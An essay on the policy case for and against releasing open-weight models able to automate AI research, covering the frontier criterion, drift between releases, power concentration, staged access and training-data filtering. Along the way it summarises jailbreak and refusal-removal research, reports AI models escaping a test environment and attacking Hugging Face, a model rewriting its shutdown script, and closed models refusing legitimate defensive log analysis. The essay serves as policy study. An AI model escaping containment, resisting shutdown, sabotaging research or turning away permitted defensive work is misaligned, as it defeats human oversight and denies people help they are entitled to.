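A proper comparison would give the new model and the best open model the same fine-tuning for research, the same agent software and the same budget. Both would then do a range of research tasks, such as speeding up training code, reproducing published results and making progress on open problems that have a measurable outcome. The most useful result would be how much further a research team gets with the new model than with the best open one, given the same time and chips. If a team could cut the cost of training by 20% in a month with the best open model and by 30%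 with the new one, the release would add the difference. Testers would have to repeat the comparison with different amounts of computing power, since the richest recipients may gain most.

A small gap between two models on tests of short tasks is poor evidence that the gap on long projects is also small. Suppose a research project takes 100 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets 98% of steps right on a test of single steps would then finish about 13% of projects, while one that gets 99% right would finish about 37%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker than in this example.

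It would also be hard to decide how much extra acceleration counts as small, because the gains build on one another. A recipient that progresses 10% faster for a year ends up about five weeks ahead of where it would have been. Five weeks may be trivial for a university, but perhaps not for a company close to building models that improve themselves.

### How small steps add up

Even if every developer compares its model accurately with the best open one, small gains can add up to a large one, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of research ability, and developers regard a gain of up to five points as small. A model that scores 43 can be released, and so can a later one that scores 46, because its developer compares it with 43. After ten releases of this kind the best open model scores 70, a thirty-point gain that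 would not have been allowed in a single release.

The criterion limits the size of each step but not the number of steps or how quickly they follow one another. If later models speed up research, the steps may also come faster.

Measurement error makes this drift hard to notice. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their margins of error were several points wide, so a real three-point gain could look like no gain. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model partly on 40 hacking challenges, where solving one more adds 2.5 percentage points to the score. Ten developers in turn could each find no detectable advance over the previous model, even though their combined advance would be obvious.

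Open-weight models have similarly improved at coding. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b had solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Eleven months later Thinking Machines reported 77.6% for Inkling. Each company had concluded that its release did not significantly advance the dangerous capabilities of open models, yet Inkling scored about fifteen points higher on a skill that AI research depends on. The gap is approximate because the companies ran the test differently. Other developers had also published stronger coding models than Inkling by then, so Thinking Machines was not responsible for most of the rise.

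Two developers are enough to cause drift if each cites the other's model. Suppose the best open model scores 50. Company A publishes one that scores 53, company B cites it and publishes one that scores 56, and A then cites B's model and publishes one that scores 59. The companies don't need to coordinate or act in bad faith, and each can truthfully say that none of its releases moved the frontier by more than three points.

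Developers already use one another's models as baselines. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, and Meta then used gpt-oss as one of three baselines for its Code World Model. This did not raise the frontier, since Meta's model solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges and the baselines solved 7, 10 and 11. But Meta's result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's because Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning, on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing models. Developers can also use published models to build new ones. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

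OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two of the conditions, which are that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. Two companies that both followed the second condition could not keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other, because they can't both be the more protective one. The frontier criterion has no such limit, since two companies can take turns being slightly ahead.

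### Fixed reference points, ceilings and accessibility

Supporters of the criterion recognise that a series of releases could gradually push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2 and publishes strong open models.

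One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed reference point, such as the best open model of a certain date. Another is an absolute ceiling that no release may cross, whatever else is available. In the example that starts at 40, they would work like this:

| Release | Score | At most 5 points above the best open model | At most 10 points above the starting score | Below a ceiling of 60 |
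|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 43 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3rd | 49 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4th | 52 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 6th | 58 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 7th | 61 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 10th | 70 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A fixed reference point stops the drift among developers who accept it, but it goes out of date. If a company that ignores the rule publishes a model that scores 70, everyone else must still withhold models that score 52, and the original argument that withholding them protects nobody applies again. Somebody then has to decide when to move the reference point. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. That is sensible, but if reviewers raise the reference point whenever the frontier rises, they only delay the drift.

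A capability ceiling requires judging how much capability is too much. OpenAI applied one to gpt-oss, which it also compared with other open models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the High level in biology and hacking. Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses a "red line", and they want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

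Some ceilings could also shift as other models improve. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could get otherwise. Its High level for self-improvement is less likely to shift, because OpenAI measures it against how its researchers worked in 2024. A ceiling of this kind would suit open releases if it described what a well-equipped recipient could do with the weights, but Tse and colleagues don't provide one. They leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

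Once someone else has published a model above a capability ceiling, the ceiling is open to the same objection as a fixed reference point. It is useful mainly before then. If the most capable developers all refuse to release models above it, open models will reach that level later than they would through a series of small advances, and others will have more time to prepare.

Taking accessibility into account addresses a different weakness, which is that models with equal scores may not be equally useful. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on test scores alone and that ease of use could also matter. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor, while Kimi K2, which matches it on laboratory know-how, has about a trillion parameters and needs a large server. OpenAI may therefore have added little to what the best-equipped users could do, but more to what everyone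 else could do. Inkling is less of a concern here because even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or about eight of Nvidia's H200 processors.

For AI research, the cost of running a model matters even to the richest recipients, because it determines how many copies they can run. If a new model matches the best open one on every test but costs a quarter as much to run, the same budget buys four times the research labour. In Cotra's simple model, if AI does all of that labour and experiment compute stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. Progress would therefore double, even though the new model has not advanced the frontier.

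## The view that research capability should be widely shared

Advocates of wide sharing think it is dangerous for only a handful of companies to have automated researchers, so they want some releases to make a large difference. The frontier criterion, by contrast, allows a release because the release would change little.

The fullest recent statement of this view is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, OpenAI and others defended open weights, makes some of the same points more briefly. Many of these advocates have commercial interests at stake. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia gains when many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. He still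 thinks having many models may reduce the concentration of power.

### Power that nobody can check

Zuckerberg's central argument is that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is safest when everyone has it, because people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He expects that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, whereas if only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong. He accepts that releasing capable models carries risks, but thinks the most dangerous scenario is leading companies "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

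This argument is stronger for research ability because an advantage in research, unlike one in court, can build on itself. Zuckerberg gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that improves its own efficiency until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. A company with 1% of the world's computing power would then slightly outmatch everyone else combined (1 × 100 against 99). If anything like that gain is possible, a modest lead in automated research could turn into control over everyone else.

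Companies already exercise a milder form of this power. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using the model to train a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. A company that rents out an automated researcher can decide who competes with it, and its customers may not be able to tell, but it has no such power over people who hold the weights.

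Governments can cut off access to closed models too. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites the US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he warns that access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes.

### Whether sharing narrows the lead

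The concentration argument works only if publishing a model weakens the strongest developer's position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a similar question in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He focused mainly on publishing code, algorithms and research findings, but much of his reasoning also applies to weights.

Bostrom expects openness to narrow the gap between developers, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Influence over the future would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He thinks one company is less likely to monopolize the world's computing power than to make a critical discovery alone. He also says openness could have the opposite effect if hardware is plentiful and only one final idea is missing. Any team could then add that idea to what everyone already knows,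 so a small group would have a better chance of gaining control of the future than in closed development, where each team has to discover everything itself and large teams have a strong advantage.

Cotra's square-root model of research progress gives a rough sense of what a release would do. Suppose a leading company has 10 units of computing power and already uses an automated researcher. One rival has 5 units of computing power and another has 1, and each employs human researchers who supply 1 unit of labour. A company using the leader's automated researcher gets 5 units of research labour for every unit of computing power it owns.

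| Company | Progress before release | Progress after release | Leader's advantage before | Leader's advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (10 units) | 22.4 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Large rival (5 units) | 2.2 | 11.2 | 10 times | 2 times |
| Small rival (1 unit) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 22 times | 10 times |

The release narrows the lead over both rivals, but the large rival becomes five times as fast while the small one becomes only about twice as fast. The small rival also remains further behind than if nobody had automated research. Sharing therefore seems likely to check the strongest developer mainly by strengthening a few other well-equipped companies and governments. That is a gain for anyone who fears a single winner, but it falls far short of giving everyone the same power.

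Zuckerberg's own answer to self-improving AI also depends on computing power. He hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also hopes that Meta and like-minded companies will build enough data centres to keep up, while devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals. Publishing weights could help the other laboratories keep pace, but his plan does not require it. Elsewhere in the essay, he promises only that Meta will resume releasing "some" open models.

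That promise is weaker than the argument requires. A company that publishes a smaller or older model while using its best one for research keeps most of its lead. To reduce the concentration of research power substantially, it would have to publish a model close to the one its own researchers use.

Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and state-of-the-art models. He does not call for openness at all costs. The commons would address the shortage of computing power, which releasing a model does not fix, although he expects even a well-funded commons to have less money than the largest companies.

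### Study and defence by outsiders

The second argument is that people outside a company can find and fix a model's faults only if they have a copy of it. They may also need a model of their own to defend themselves. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, needed one in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. According to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, the company wanted an AI model to help analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but commercial American models refused because the logs contained working attack code. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

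The episode is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was already available and good enough for the job. The American companies could also have solved the problem by lifting restrictions for a known victim of an attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, compares model weights to steel, since regulators crash-test cars but nobody asks a steel mill to guarantee that its product will never end up in something dangerous. He wants regulators to concentrate on hosted services and finished applications, and to leave weights unregulated, as research output. The comparison is less convincing for an automated researcher, because it can do much of the work of producing its successor, whereas steel can't help its buyer design a better steel mill.

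Open weights have helped safety research. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the internal calculations of open models to search for strings of text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, which showed that the weakness was widespread. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that each of the 13 open chat models they studied represented the decision to refuse along a single direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both teams needed access to the models' internals, which an ordinary paid interface does not provide.

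Both findings also helped people who wanted to misuse models. The second gave them an easy way to remove refusals from any open model, without the training examples that fine-tuning needs. Casper, who has studied the risks of open-weight models, nonetheless says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is hard to overstate the benefit of spreading power and enabling safety research.

The most valuable outside work on an automated researcher would probably be checking whether it does honest research. It might quietly do worse work on safety projects, or prefer designs that pass its own faults on to its successors. People with the weights could look for signs of this in its internal activity, retrain it to see which behaviours appear, and repeat long projects without a provider changing the model halfway through. Landay points out that they still couldn't see what the developer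 trained it on. They might therefore find a fault but be unable to trace its cause.

It is harder to say whether release helps safety research as much as capability research. Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might benefit more. Abilities get more objective feedback than safety does, so developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety, and an outside view is more useful there. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than a company does. But he also argues that safety researchers tend to share their work anyway, so further openness adds less to it than to the rest of AI research.

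Automation probably shifts research further towards capability and away from safety. AI agents do best when they can score their own progress, and it is much easier to measure whether a training run is faster than whether a model is more trustworthy. Some safety problems have a usable score, as Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors showed. But most organisations that download an automated researcher will want a better product, and each will decide how much of the new labour to devote to safety. Without some commitment from the recipients, a release is likely to speed up capability research more than safety research, even if it also makes safety research much better than it would have been.

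### Competition between countries

Supporters also warn that if American developers stop releasing models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country. Downloads are only a rough measure of influence, since they don't show how people used the models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads over four years.

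Zuckerberg opposes restricting Chinese open models because that would leave people with worse tools. He wants American open models to beat them, and asks the US government to loosen the rules on training data and to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He says that wide distribution is the best way to make sure the leading systems reflect American values.

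That reasoning applies better to a general-purpose assistant than to an automated researcher. Millions of people choose an assistant, and their choice may affect which values and technical standards spread. Only a limited number of organisations have the chips to make full use of an automated researcher, and some of the best equipped are Chinese. Those Chinese organisations could use an American automated researcher to build their next model. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories. Publishing an automated researcher would partly undo those controls, because the better algorithms it helps develop would get more out of the chips a laboratory already has.

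Amodei rejects the link between openness and national advantage for a different reason. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he writes that his main fear is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, and that it makes no difference whether such a model is open. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and security services. He would limit exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on industrial-scale distillation.

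A narrower version of the national argument still holds. A university that can't afford a closed model may use a Chinese open model to write its training code and choose its experiments, and a hidden flaw in that model could be very hard to spot. An American open model would reduce this dependence, but it would only need to match the best Chinese one, and the frontier criterion already allows a release at that level.

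### Less time for caution

The main objection to wide sharing is that it leaves every developer with less time to be careful. Bostrom imagines a leading developer that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system. If it is six months ahead, it can take that time without falling behind. If open releases have cut its lead to two months, it would finish four months behind its rivals. With a smaller lead, the developer would also find it harder to accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable.

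The number of competitors matters as well as how close they are. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of choosing to wait, independently of the others. The chance that they all wait is 86% with three developers and 36% with 20. An open release of an automated researcher would bring more developers close to the point where it matters whether they wait.

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A pause is still possible while few organizations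 have the capability. OpenAI stopped training its own models after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He wants the laboratories to coordinate and adjust if there are signs of harmful behaviour. That would be difficult with a few companies, and much harder if anyone could download the system.

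Supporters of wide sharing reply that concentrated control is also a catastrophic risk. A company with time to be careful can use that time to entrench itself, and Konwinski argues that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take control of the future. He adds that a credible promise to share the benefits could make the race calmer, because developers have less reason to rush if they expect to benefit even if they lose.

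Zuckerberg also expects many AI systems with different goals to keep one another in check. The technology newsletter Platformer objects that he treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic problem is whether anyone can control these systems. Bostrom had already warned that many AI systems could fail in the same way if they are copies or slight modifications of one design, and that openness makes such copying more likely. This is a particular problem for automated research, because if hundreds of laboratories use the same downloaded model to do research, a flaw in its judgement could end up in hundreds of new models, which would be poorly suited to detecting it in one another.

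Bostrom tentatively concludes that, for someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk, the effects of a tighter race are negative overall. This rests partly on his view that a world with one coordinated decision-maker could avoid some disasters, which advocates of wide sharing would dispute. A tighter race also leaves less time to pause, and that problem doesn't depend on his view. It looks more serious for weights than for the code and research he had in mind, since recipients of weights don't have to pay for training. He favours other kinds of openness with fewer reservations, including sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans and goals. These would give outsiders some check on a powerful developer without giving them its automated researcher.

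### Where risk-focused supporters draw the line

Some people who worry mainly about AI catastrophe still favour, or at least tolerate, the release of fairly dangerous models. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, though he is very uncertain. He still thinks the benefits are larger, because open models reduce later and greater risks, above all the risk of losing control of AI. Because the harm is certain and the benefit uncertain, he would not actively campaign for such releases, but he thinks people focused on existential risk shouldn't campaign against them either. He would object, however, if a company broke its own safety commitments.

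Greenblatt thinks releases would do more harm than good at some higher level of capability, unless circumstances changed substantially. His argument for release accepts a large immediate harm in exchange for a lower risk of losing control later. It gives much less support to publishing a model that can automate AI research, because such a model could make that loss of control happen sooner.

Amodei objects only to open models with dangerous capabilities and calls the rest a public good. He wants pre-release tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks, but does not list research automation as a separate test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so his objection may soon apply to the strongest ones.

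Bostrom's position on openness depends on timing. While the most dangerous systems are still far off, anything a developer publishes would probably reach rivals before the final stage of the race anyway, so openness has little downside. A project could therefore start open and close at the critical time. But he argues that a developer that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Automated research is a plausible sign that the critical time is near, so a developer following this plan would stop publishing just as the concentration of power became most dangerous.

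## The view that access should be widened in stages

Supporters of staged access would give a few users access to each new model first and add more as evidence of safety accumulates. This reverses the order in Bostrom's plan, under which a project starts open and closes as the danger grows. OpenAI tried an early form of staged access in 2019, when it published the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, beginning with a smaller, weaker version. Current proposals would instead stage access to a single model by varying who can use it and how.

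Thinking Machines argues that a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. Özcan and colleagues similarly want openness to be proportionate to demonstrated safety, with government AI safety institutes leading the work on risk thresholds. Neither proposal guarantees that every model will eventually become public. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

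### From vetted users to public weights

The two proposals together suggest about five steps. Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next, so the last column below lists only plausible candidates.

| Step | What users can do | What the developer still controls | Evidence that might justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted users | Send requests to the model | Who gets in, logs, filters, usage limits | Little misuse, and a measured effect on users' research |
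| Monitored general access | The same, for any customer | Logs, filters, usage limits, bans | Safeguards that hold up against a large public |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train private versions of the model | The weights, and access to every version | Specialised versions that add little research speed |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Examine and change the model on their own machines | A list of holders and contracts with them | No serious hidden faults, and tolerable results without safeguards |
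| Public weights | Anything their hardware allows | Only the licence | – |

Developers of closed models already use the first step. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time.

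The usage limit may be the most useful control in the first three steps for research automation. If a developer lets a customer run at most 100 copies of a model, the customer gets no more than 100 copies' worth of research labour, however many chips it owns. Once the customer has the weights, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of what they want from open weights. Thinking Machines sells one such service, Tinker. Customers supply their own data and write their own training procedure, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company acknowledges that a malicious customer could do more harm this way than through ordinary paid access, but it can still monitor use and close the account.

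Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning to prepare for a release usually won't want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights once they are public. With fewer restrictions, the developer learns more but also takes a larger risk.

The fourth step is the first that a developer can't reliably reverse. Özcan and colleagues compare it to UK Biobank, a medical database that gives approved researchers access on condition that they protect the data. A contract can require a researcher to delete a model but can't ensure that no copies remain. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

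A sandbox, in which researchers work with the model on machines that someone else controls, reduces the danger of a leak. A developer could also give users most of the model and keep some layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. Users would also have to wait for the two parts to communicate as the model generates each piece of text.

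### What developers can learn from hosted access

Developers lack a measurement of how much a model speeds up AI research, and hosted access could provide one. A developer could give half of a group of research teams hosted access to the model, compare their progress with that of the other half, and repeat the trial with larger computing budgets. This would be better evidence than a benchmark score, but the trial would need to include teams as well equipped as the strongest likely recipient of the weights.

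Good test results from a hosted model don't show that its weights are safe to publish, because the weights don't include the provider's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

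On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will turn off the hosted service's safeguards when it tests each candidate for open release. If a model matches the leading closed models in a risk area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after finding and recording a sufficient safety margin. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It does not list AI research as a risk area, so matching the best closed models at AI research would not by itself trigger the strictest review.

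Competition may also leave too little time between stages to learn much. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation. An obvious fault may be noticeable within those eleven days, but METR spent eleven weeks examining how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

### Whom to vet

Vetting works best when dangerous users have different purposes from everyone else. In biology, a developer can check that an applicant works at a real laboratory and has a legitimate project. Anthropic plans this kind of trusted access for biologists because the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model block too much of their work.

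Even legitimate use of a model for AI research is a concern, because a law-abiding company with 100,000 chips could speed up AI progress far more than a criminal with ten. A developer vetting such a company would have to ask how much computing power it has, how carefully it builds models and whether it would accept outside monitoring. Universities and small firms would pass more easily than the largest companies, which are also the developer's competitors, so a developer could use these checks to protect its own lead.

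Anthropic has tried restricting tasks instead of users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the documentation for Fable 5, which describes limits on help with building large training systems and designing AI chips. Anthropic cited its models' ability to speed up their own development, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The policy's secrecy angered researchers. Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept a restriction, and Willison quotes its announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

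Some critics objected to the limit itself as well as the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports complaints that the limit could prevent people from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A second article in Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the opposite arrangement. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But if a rival used the leading model to build a better one, the frontier would advance, and the former leader could then use the new model to overtake the rival.

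### What to do with a delay

Delaying wider access gives defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public had a comparable model, so that they could find and patch faults in their software. A patch keeps working no matter who later gets a model's weights. In biology, governments could use the time to stockpile vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders.

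AI research has no equivalent fault to patch. The closest preparation might be better oversight of automated researchers, such as tools that detect when a model sabotages an experiment or hides a failure. Developers could test these tools on the hosted model and publish them with the weights. A software patch protects its user even from attackers who take no precautions, but these tools protect only the people who choose to use them, and a recipient in a hurry can switch them off.

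Stronger institutions could oversee recipients who don't volunteer for oversight. 刘 reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested a speed limit for AI that improves itself. If governments had agreed on such a limit and could check how large data centres were using their chips, publishing an automated researcher would be less dangerous. Private companies could still download it, but those with the most computing power would find it hard to advance quickly without being noticed. Without such checks, a release would remove one of the few existing sources of information about automated research, the logs of the companies that host the models.

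Researchers could also use the time and the hosted model to work on safety. For example, they might find a reliable way to tell whether a model has passed hidden goals to its successor. This is a good reason to give safety researchers early access, but it doesn't help a developer decide when to publish. According to 刘, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Such a delay can make the company's model safer without better preparing outsiders to receive its weights.

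Nobody appears to have specified how much preparation would be enough for research automation. Thinking Machines has not said how to measure whether society is ready, but has promised a more detailed framework with criteria for access and for stopping. Özcan and colleagues want specialists to help define thresholds, but their examples concern fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. A usable condition might be that monitoring tools catch a stated share of deliberate sabotage in long research projects, and that an outside body can see how fast the best-equipped users are advancing. Without any condition, a developer can keep saying that society is unready for as long as it likes, or change its answer when a release suits its business.

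### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer would have less need to wait if it could first remove the dangerous ability. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists removal among DeepSeek's options when it finds a model's remaining risk unacceptable. But removing an ability from a finished model rarely lasts. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams test the best methods, several hundred steps of further training are generally enough to undo them. Filtering the training data tries to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts training data selection among the most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access.

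In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on biological knowledge. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every match, 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to put back documents that were probably harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

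O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. On questions about dangerous biology that listed no answer choices, they did about as well as random guessing. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

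The result has two limits. The attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so a determined attacker could run a much larger one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data might be a greater obstacle, since the biology material they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. The filtered models could also answer the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

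Newer methods of removing unwanted knowledge are more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from the training data does less damage to useful knowledge than removing whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject, and the effect grew with the computing power used in training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined biology knowledge to a small set of weights during training and then set those weights to zero. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for an earlier removal method. Their model had only 254 million parameters, and the method slowed its learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

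### Why research ability may be harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. Some knowledge used in AI research, such as the settings that keep a large training run stable, fits that description. But most of the work relies on general programming and problem-solving skills, which models learn from material on almost every technical subject. A filter broad enough to remove those skills would also make the model bad at ordinary coding.

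A developer could instead filter out only papers about AI and code for training models. That might make the model a worse researcher at first, but the loss would be easier to repair than in biology. AI papers and training code are freely available in large quantities, so a recipient could easily assemble the missing data. The recipients who could speed up AI research most also have the chips and expertise to fine-tune a model. They might not need to fine-tune it, because a research agent can look up a paper or a software manual as it works.

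The model might also work out some of the missing material by itself. *Position* (2026), which proposes treating capability limits as a separate goal from alignment, names two unsolved problems. Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and models can combine skills they learned separately. A model that knows programming, statistics and optimisation might reinvent a standard training method it had never read about.

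In the later stages of training, developers often improve a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. They could also leave out AI research tasks, such as speeding up a training run, and keep records of their own research out of the data. This would withhold skills and unpublished methods that a recipient couldn't simply download. But practice on other long programming projects might teach the model similar skills, and a well-equipped recipient could train it on AI research tasks of its own.

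No one appears to have published an attempt in 2025 or 2026 to remove or limit AI research ability in an open-weight model. The removal experiments described above concern other kinds of knowledge, mainly biology. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 is the closest in purpose, but it redirects requests on the company's own service and would not apply if the weights were released.

Researchers could test filtering with a fairly simple experiment. They would train two coding models, leaving AI papers and training code out of one model's data, and then have a skilled team fine-tune both for AI research with the same budget and full access to the literature. If the filtered model remained much worse at research but just as good at other programming, developers would have a reason to try filtering on a larger model. If it caught up within a few days, filtering would offer little protection against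 skilled teams, the recipients who matter most.

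## The view that release stops mattering once others have the capability

Staged access makes sense only if the months before a model's weights become public are worth having. Some people doubt that they are. They expect comparable open models to arrive soon whatever any one developer does, so they see little point in keeping a model closed. This diffusion argument has three premises:

1. Someone will publish weights of similar ability within a short time.
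2. One developer's restraint barely delays that date.
3. Little of importance happens in the meantime.

If all three are true, a developer gains almost nothing by withholding its weights. The first two depend on how far open models trail closed ones (four months on average since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI) and on what other developers plan to publish. The third depends on what the model can do.

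### Who argues this

Kapoor and Narayanan give the fullest recent version of this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument is about government restrictions, but it also applies to a company deciding whether to release a model. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and the core techniques are well known. Kapoor and Narayanan put publicly available models "at most a few months, not years" behind the frontier. To hold a capability back for longer, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see investment in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

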